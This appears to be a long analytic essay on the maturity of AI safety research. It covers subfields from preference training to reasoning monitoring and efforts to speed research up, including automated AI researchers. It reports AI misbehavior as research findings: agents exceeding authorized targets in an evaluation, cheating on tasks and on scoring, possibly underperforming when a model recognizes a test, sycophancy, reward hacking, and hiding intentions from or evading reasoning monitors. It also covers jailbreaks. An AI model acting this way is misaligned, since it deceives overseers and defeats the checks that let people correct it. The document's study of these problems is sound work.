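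The critic is right that the definition leaves out purpose. But the fall in the dedicated organizations' share of conference papers, from 56% to 16%, is weak evidence of drift. Their output rose thirtyfold over the same period, so the newcomers have not displaced them. It would be more worrying if fewer people worked on deception or control, or if experienced researchers left those subjects for better-paid ones.

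The newcomers could also help with the narrower problems. Scientists move most easily to topics close to their own, and several hundred authors now study jailbreaks or interpretability, which are close to those problems. A funder could offer them grants to switch, an option she did not have in 2019, when the conferences accepted nine safety papers.

The danger is that the majority of researchers will eventually decide what counts as good safety research. Conference reviewers and grant panelists come from the people who publish, most of whom have no connection with the organizations that started the field. They may favor problems with a benchmark and a clear score. Some critics use the word "safetywashing" for the practice of passing off measures of general ability as measures of safety. A funder who worries about catastrophe would therefore learn more from counting the people who work on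 a short list of named problems each year than from counting all safety papers.

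## What AI safety subfields have produced since 2016

Counts of authors and papers show how many people work on AI safety, but not whether anything they have made works. Judging that requires knowing what they set out to do. In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of problems specific enough to check progress against. They thought public discussion of AI accidents dwelt too much on superintelligent machines and often became speculative. They wanted problems that people could start experimenting on at once, and illustrated five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

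- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- *Reward hacking*: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- *Scalable oversight*: it should keep things that somebody might want, but asking everyone in the office about every object would take too long.
- *Safe exploration*: it tries out new ways of mopping, one of which puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
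- *Distributional shift*: habits that it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

### The fate of the 2016 list

Amodei and colleagues described problems with an obvious remedy for side effects, which is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings. If the penalty depends on how far the room is from its original state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing things. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box. It could also use a standard measure of influence from information theory, but that measure ignores the consequences of the robot's actions. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit because the robot can only press it or not.

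Over the next few years researchers tested remedies in small artificial worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an agent has to reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a larger, game-like world called SafeLife.

Chatbot developers largely bypassed this research. A language model that has learned from human writing can usually tell that people don't want their vases broken, so developers train it to stay within what the user has authorized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of this, which OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never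 did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own model on a kind of failure it had just learned to look for.

Little research on reward hacking existed in 2016, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now calls it "a practical daily issue". One of its examples is a drone that hovers near its users to earn a reward for coverage while its battery runs dangerously low. Since 2022, researchers have had a formal definition, under which a reward function is hackable if increasing the reward can reduce what the designer actually wants. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree by that definition, and there is still no general solution.

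Work on scalable oversight led to two of the subfields discussed below, training on human preferences and the monitoring of written reasoning. Safe exploration became much less urgent when the leading systems stopped being robots and game players, because a chatbot that tries a bad sentence in training harms nobody. It matters again now that agents act on real computers. The 2016 list described distributional shift as the risk that a system wouldn't notice that its surroundings had changed. It did not anticipate the form the problem has since taken, in which models sometimes notice that they are being tested and may behave differently.

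Researchers have since sorted the problems in other ways. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) uses a 2018 scheme that divides them into specification (asking for the right thing), robustness, and assurance (understanding and controlling a system). According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed four problems, including monitoring and the safety of the wider context in which people use a system. Researchers seem to agree more about which paper to cite than about how to divide up the subject, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) still treats the 2016 list as the classic statement.

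The list also drew a more basic objection. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the listed problems with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's software had failed to identify the pedestrian, and accident investigators found that managers rarely used the system Uber had for checking on operators. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into a white truck that its software could not distinguish from the sky. The driver could have taken over but had come to rely on the car and wasn't ready. A Houston cancer center spent $62 million on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, which learned from published guidelines because privacy law prevented it from using patient records. The center closed the project before any doctor trusted it with patients.

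Raji and Dobbe chose the cases to fit the problems, so the cases can't show how often accidents have organizational causes. But in both crashes, a safeguard that worked as designed failed to prevent the accident because people did not use it. Solving a problem on the 2016 list is therefore far from enough to prevent the accident.

### Five questions about maturity

To apply the definition of a mature field to a subfield, one can ask five questions:

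1. Do its researchers agree on the problem?
2. Do they compare their methods on a shared benchmark?
3. Have people other than the inventors made its main method work?
4. Do companies use it in systems that they have released?
5. Can an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, rely on its results without having to trust the developer?

The last is the strictest.

### Training on human preferences

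In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, about 900 times in under an hour. A second model, the *reward model*, learned to give each clip a score *r* that fitted these choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

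If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then practiced on its own to earn high scores. The human judged less than 1% of what the robot did, so this directly addressed the problem of scalable oversight.

Early in 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained in this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT followed that November, five years after the backflip. Popular histories tend to leave out those five years; Huxiu's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026), for example, dates the method to 2022. Other developers soon copied it, and many now replace some of the human judges with an AI model. The method spread quickly because it made the product better, so companies did not have to choose between safety and sales.

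The method's main failure is that it trains models to get high ratings rather than to give good answers. Reward models have given higher scores to longer answers, so language models learned to write long ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users excessively, and said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. The problem tends to worsen as the language model improves. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a reward model usually stays fixed during training while the language model learns new ways to exploit it.

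Better judges have not removed the problem. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that OpenAI's November 2026 model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wants. This is one blogger's judgment, although he reports that most of the feedback was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

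### Adversarial robustness

Research on inputs that fool neural networks began in 2013, and by 2018 the subfield had become notorious for defenses that were soon broken. The exception was adversarial training, in which the developer searches for the small change to each training image that most confuses the model, then trains the model on the altered image. The two defenses that survived the attacks by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner both used this method.

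Adversarial training made slow but measurable progress. On a standard set of small photographs, the best-known model of 2017 classified about 46% correctly under attack. By 2024 the best models managed a little over 70%, though ordinary models get more than 95% right without an attack. Since 2020, a public leaderboard has ranked such models under common rules. For images, this subfield comes closer than the others to the textbook picture of a maturing science.

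With the arrival of chatbots, the threat became the *jailbreak*, a request worded so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker can write anything, so researchers can't define the permitted attacks as precisely as "change each pixel by at most this much". In October 2025 a group that included Carlini tested 12 recent defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, much the same result as in 2018.

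Companies have used imperfect defenses anyway, usually several at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company retested the attacks that had worked before. Retesting is a sensible way to retain old lessons, but it did not prevent a setback. Two months later, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its next models had become easier to jailbreak and made them refuse more high-risk requests to compensate.

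### Interpretability

In March 2020 Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 list, and several colleagues proposed breaking neural networks down into small circuits that people could understand. Researchers had been visualizing what parts of a network respond to since about 2013, so an earlier starting date would also be reasonable.

The circuits researchers soon met a difficulty. Many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, probably because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, published a promising way to separate the concepts, the *sparse autoencoder*. It describes the activity of a layer using a much longer list of features, for example 4,096 features for 512 neurons, and is trained to minimize

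(error in rebuilding the original activity)² + *λ* × (total strength of the active features)

The second term penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so it learns to describe each input with a few. The constant *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. When its researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer.

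Doubts about sparse autoencoders arose in 2025. Two researchers trained them on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point, and found that only about 30% of the features matched in one large case. If the features were the network's real parts, they should not depend so much on chance. In March, a team at Google DeepMind compared the method with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen concept in a model's activity. The probe was better at detecting harmful requests, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

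Sparse autoencoders are still worth keeping for exploration because they may turn up something unexpected, while a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for. But a safeguard has to detect a known danger reliably, and probes did that better. Anthropic used interpretability tools as one of several checks on a model before releasing it in 2025, so the work has some practical value. Researchers still have no agreed test of whether an explanation of a network is correct.

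### Testing for dangerous abilities

The group that became METR started in 2022 and tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The group could start testing so quickly partly because early tests needed no new science. Testers gave the model a dangerous task and watched how far it got.

A common yardstick came two years later. METR's researchers proposed the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for its chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

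ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 0.7, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and its 50% horizon is four hours. The 50% is an average across tasks, so the model may do much better on some four-hour tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of about GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

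Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes the measure, and METR has released its code and data. ErnestScribbler, an outsider, checked them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). METR treats the human times as exact, although they come from a few people and leave out failed attempts. Allowing for this changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months. The code for this check was mostly AI-written, and nobody else had yet reviewed it.

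Estimating the curve requires tasks that models fail. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Ninety-nine days later, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best models were succeeding at nearly every task, so the estimate depended on a handful of very long ones.

Then the behavior of models became an obstacle to measurement. In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested the same way. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbade. Its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on whether it counted those attempts as failures, successes or neither.

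In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is safety research, so METR's result gives some reason to doubt that AI will soon do much of that research.

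Outsiders already rely on these tests, sometimes to draw conclusions the tests can't support. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes executives who changed their companies' strategy because of the time-horizon chart, which does not measure how many jobs AI can do. METR warns that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

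People who want to use these results properly have limited access to the evidence behind them. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's June report. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached one of its own danger thresholds, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic then let METR check this claim. METR estimated a twofold speedup, which is close enough to the threshold for reasonable people to disagree about whether the models have reached it, and Anthropic's redactions keep them from settling the question.

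Testers also disagree about the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own high-level biology tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found both improvements and declines. Zvi suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and did less than its best. OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, but the testers could also disagree because they asked different questions.

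### Monitoring written reasoning

In 2022 researchers found that language models solve harder problems if they first write out the steps. By 2023 others were testing whether those steps show how the model reached its answer, and found that the steps often leave out something that influenced the answer. The steps were still informative. In March 2025 OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

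OpenAI also found that training a model to write reasoning that passes the monitor can teach it to hide its intentions, so developers have to avoid using training to correct the reasoning they monitor. Later that year, researchers from several companies jointly called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring GPT-6 Astra wherever outside customers used it with tools, as it already did inside the company. It also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

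Those were artificial conditions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did.

That comparison is hard to interpret if the flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Suppose such a monitor catches 90% of the misbehavior in an older model and 60% in a newer one, and flags 90 cases in the older model and 45 in the newer. The true numbers are then 100 and 75, so misbehavior has fallen by a quarter instead of a half. As monitoring weakens, developers also become less certain of their other safety results.

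### The verdicts

| Subfield | Start (years to 2026) | Agreed problem | Shared benchmark | Replicated method | Use in released systems | Reliance by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 2017 (9) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, after 5 years | No |
| Adversarial robustness | 2013 (13) | Images yes, chatbots partly | Images yes, chatbots partly | Images yes, chatbots partly | Yes, after about 10 years | No |
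| Interpretability | 2020 (6) | Partly | No | Partly | Partly, after 5 years | No |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2022 (4) | Partly | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Partly | Yes, after 1 year | Partly |
| Monitoring of reasoning | 2023 (3) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, after 3 years at most | No |

These verdicts are judgments, and other people would change some of them and some of the dates. For example, spammers were fooling automatic filters by 2004, and counting from then would make adversarial robustness nine years older. The table also covers only five subfields that lasted. Work on the mathematics of side effects was active for about four years after 2016, and a row for it would show little use in released systems.

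Even so, the median time from start to first use is five years, which is a serious problem for the view that research started now can't matter within a decade. This doesn't contradict the 18-year median for technology fields, because the two figures measure different events. Companies used most of these methods before researchers had agreed on the problem or on how to measure success. They could do so because an imperfect safeguard is usually better than none, whereas a power company has no use for a fusion plant that nearly works.

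The results in the last column are much weaker. The evaluators come closest to meeting the strictest standard, but only for software tasks of moderate length that a program can mark. Naam's complaint about benchmarks applies here, since tasks that a program can mark are likely to be tidier than real work.

### Methods that stop working

Some of the results in the table have weakened with age, though a maturing field is usually expected to accumulate reliable ones. METR's collection of tasks was a better measure in January 2026 than in June, and OpenAI could read its models' intentions more easily in 2025 than it can now. An age of nine or thirteen years is therefore weaker evidence of maturity for a subfield of AI safety than for a branch of chemistry.

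Preference training has lasted because developers can repeat the procedure on every new model. Other results depend on the properties of a particular model. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds belong to one network, so researchers have to start again with the next. Monitoring depends on models writing down the relevant reasoning, which they won't necessarily do.

Evaluations that time people on tasks could become impractical as AI improves. If the time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and continues to double every four months, a year later METR would need tasks that take a person 128 hours, more than three working weeks. By early 2028, a task at the limit of what AI can do would take a person about four months of full-time work. A person METR hired to do the task, to measure how long it takes, would finish just as the time horizon had doubled again. METR could instead estimate how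 long people would take, as it already does for some tasks, but it would lose the direct comparison with people that made the measure attractive.

Short-lived methods also change how a funder should plan. If a method takes three years to develop and then works for eighteen months, the field needs two generations of methods in development at once, and researchers have to start each one before the models it must work on exist. A program that funded only the best current method would never have a replacement ready when that method stopped working.

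Some of the decline in readable reasoning comes from companies' design choices. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a *looped* design, which passes information through the same part of the network several times and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. A company that followed such a standard alone might end up with a less efficient model than its rivals, which is a good reason to apply the standard to everyone. Agreeing on it would be difficult but, unlike most of what AI safety needs, would not require a scientific discovery.

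## Attempts to speed up AI safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Other companies and governments have since tried to speed up AI safety research with a state institute, large grants and AI systems that do the research.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

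OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to help solve alignment. They would first need a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, then check it for bad behavior and suspicious internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi welcomed the resources but did not see how the plan made the hard parts easier.

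OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team, it never got anywhere near 20% of the computing power. The company's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One of the sources said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. If it meant 5% of the July 2023 total each year, and OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

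Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. But one source said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If so, the boardroom fight only made it worse. Fortune reported that when Leike resigned, he said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work should concentrate on testing models under development rather than on theoretical methods for future ones. A commentary in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a company could have good reasons to prefer near-term testing,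 though it is hard to find a good reason for breaking the promise about chips.

The Superalignment team's fate is little evidence of whether four years would have been enough, because OpenAI never ran the program it had announced. It does show how much a mission organization depends on its sponsor. The wartime Radiation Laboratory worked for armed forces that badly wanted radar, whereas Superalignment had to compete for chips with its own company's products.

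Within six months of forming, the team published its best-known result, a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Several members then left, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, according to Fortune. Kirchner and Leike later worked on the same problem at Anthropic, so the research continued after the team ended.

### A government institute and a design for new ones

The British government set up the first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in an earlier notice from the institute. It grew this quickly by hiring people who were already trained, including former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

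The institute tests leading models before their release, advises ministers, gives away its testing software, and does its own research on safeguards and control. Companies give it early access to their models and some information about their development. It says it supports the companies' safety decisions, but outsiders can't tell how often a company has changed a release because of the institute's findings. That number would be the best measure of whether the institute's speed has made anyone safer.

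Its sponsor's priorities have also shifted. The government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in early 2025, and Thian describes a turn towards crime and security threats. Unlike OpenAI, though, the government kept paying for alignment work, and the institute launched a fund for it a few months later.

A *focused research organization* is a nonprofit designed to avoid dependence on a parent company or ministry. It hires perhaps a few dozen people, gets several years of funding at the start, and closes or becomes something else when it reaches its goal. The scientist Adam Marblestone and several colleagues promoted this design for problems too big for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. One such organization maintains Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Mathematicians and AI companies use Lean widely,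 but its inventor began it about a decade before the organization existed, so this is another quick success that built on older work.

The first of these organizations started in 2021 and are only now reaching the end of their planned terms. Nobody seems to have compared them with similar projects that received ordinary grants. A funder who copies the design for AI safety would be relying mainly on the argument that a team with guaranteed money doesn't have to stop and apply for more. A fixed goal is also a risk, because AI models keep changing and the goal may be out of date after three years.

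### Four large grant programs

Funders have also tried to bring in more researchers by offering money to anyone with a good proposal.

| Program | Announced | Sum | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (OpenAI, with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt) | December 2023 | $10 million | University laboratories, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, a British government research agency) | 2024 | £59 million over several years | Teams working on mathematical guarantees for AI systems |
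| Call for technical proposals (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving) | February 2025 | About $40 million planned | Researchers on 21 safety topics |
| The Alignment Project (AI Security Institute and partners) | July 2025 | Over £27 million | 60 projects in 8 countries |

Of the four programs, Safeguarded AI is the most like a mission. It set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would use a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, to prove that an AI system's actions stay within safe limits. The other three mostly let applicants choose the problem. The OpenAI team that ran the Fast Grants disbanded about three months after applications closed.

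The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, launched with just over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the technology news site DIGIT that alignment research was moving too slowly relative to AI development. By the following February the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants came less than seven months after the launch, which is quick for public money. They ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

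The government promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes the fund as closed and a similar program this year as unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. As with the targeted NIH grants, the newcomers among the 60 teams may go back to their old topics unless somebody renews their funding.

It is too early to judge the research from these 60 projects. The older programs have had more time, but their funders don't seem to have published comparisons between the people they funded and the people they narrowly turned down. Without such comparisons, nobody can say how much of the resulting work would have happened without the funding.

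### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a much larger effort, a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Under his proposal, the US government would have the leading companies share their plans in confidence and would build secure data centers for the most dangerous research.

Others have invoked the Manhattan Project for a very different aim. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar program to reach AGI first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang replied in 2025 that China would see such a program as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. A program that only studied safety would be less provocative. But its researchers would want to study the most capable models, and a rival government might not believe that they were doing nothing more.

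Secrecy would also make the results harder to trust, because a secret laboratory would lose most of the outsiders who, in cryptography, test a system by trying to break it. The bomb program had several candidate methods, and more money would not make up for the lack of one in AI safety. Hammond's proposal still has one clear advantage over Superalignment, because a government laboratory with its own data centers could not have its chips diverted to a chatbot.

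### AI systems as safety researchers

Earlier fields had to wait for people to train as researchers, but an AI agent that can do research needs neither years of training nor a mentor's time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment, because there are far more promising ideas than people to test them. The team, which includes Leike and Kirchner, gave its agents the problem from OpenAI's 2023 paper.

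In that problem, a weak model teaches a strong one, standing in for people who have to teach machines smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

score = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in using a weaker AI model to teach a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap closed between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student could reach with perfect teaching. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the student could reach 80%, a student who gets 64.6% scores 0.23. Two Anthropic researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The copies used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that price,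 the average Alignment Project grant would buy roughly 25,000 hours.

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, two areas the agents had not worked on. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a commercial model. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Anthropic caught these cases. It describes the research problem as unusually easy to automate because it has a single objective score.

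### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic supported a broader test that summer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten ways models misbehave, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes, following instructions hidden in a document, and making false statements despite having the correct information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model for up to 48 hours.

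Agents proposed training methods and described each one in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their scores and code.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. This stopped agents from winning by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. The program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general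 knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gains were partial, and in the runs on agreeing with users, the full setup closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years' experience on average. The researchers spent up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, random error in the scores would make the best one look about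 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, at about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher.

Some agents also started from a human idea, and they did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This may mean that the agents need no guidance, or that a good starting idea is worth little on a problem where attempts can be scored quickly, because the agents soon find one by trial and error.

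The monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a lucky score, and it may have missed other cases. Chen and colleagues warn that a system that pursued reward more strongly could tamper with the scoring itself.

In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within 60 hours the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. This was a small-scale version of the Superalignment plan, in which one AI aligns its successor. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing its results on the same kind of audit used to score it, so the 65% probably overstates how close the trained model came to the released version.

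The study's blog version has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's description of the failures as "well-characterized" is more accurate, because people had already identified them and built tests for them.

### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what good research looked like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional money for chips per question. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's data have changed, a version of the distributional shift problem on the 2016 list. The researchers who wrote the original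 papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken rented machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' judgment was the problem. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

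Other AI systems reviewed the drafts as the agents worked, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts found later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. This suggests that AI might be better at criticizing research than at doing it, though a reviewer that rejected two bad papers might also reject good ones.

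Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work and had answered the same questions differently themselves. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models have since overtaken both models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests. But in November, METR's staff asked newer models to design evaluations, a similar task, and found none of the proposals useful.

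The two studies are compatible because their agents got different feedback. Chen's agents could learn within an hour whether an idea had worked and drop it if it had not, while Kirgis's agents had to recognize failure by themselves and mostly did not. So AI labor already removes much of the training lag for work that a program can score, such as reducing a known kind of misbehavior. For work that needs judgment, it replaces the engineer, but a person still has to decide what to try and when to give up.

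### Checking the work

Anthropic expects that running many cheap experiments could make up for poor judgment, and that people who can check results would then be in short supply. One person spending an hour on each of the August study's 1,601 short papers would need 40 working weeks. Employers already say they lack experienced supervisors.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Some of the work consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a test on today's models is informative about future ones. An AI trained to please human judges will tend to make the mistakes that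 those judges miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Papers that share an assumption also provide less evidence together than independent papers would. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and then receives ten reassuring papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if the assumption is false. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is about fifty times higher. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share an assumption, and nobody may notice what it is.

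People make such errors too, and most sciences correct them eventually, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light needs a medium to travel through. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers can't wait for their errors to show up in practice, because the result might be a catastrophe. I find this persuasive for a final decision to release a very powerful system, but less so for the ordinary work before it, where researchers can test a method on weaker models and learn that it fails without much harm.

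Researchers could study how to check AI systems' work before they depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge easily and a layperson can't. If a procedure such as a debate between two AI systems helps laypeople reach the expert's verdict, it might also help experts judge work beyond their own ability.

### When both sides speed up

The same agents also speed up AI development. Suppose safety research needs *S* more years at the old human pace, and developers need *Z* more years to build a dangerous system. AI makes safety research *a* times faster and development *c* times faster. Safety research finishes first only if *S*/*a* is less than *Z*/*c*, or

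*a* / *c* > *S* / *Z*

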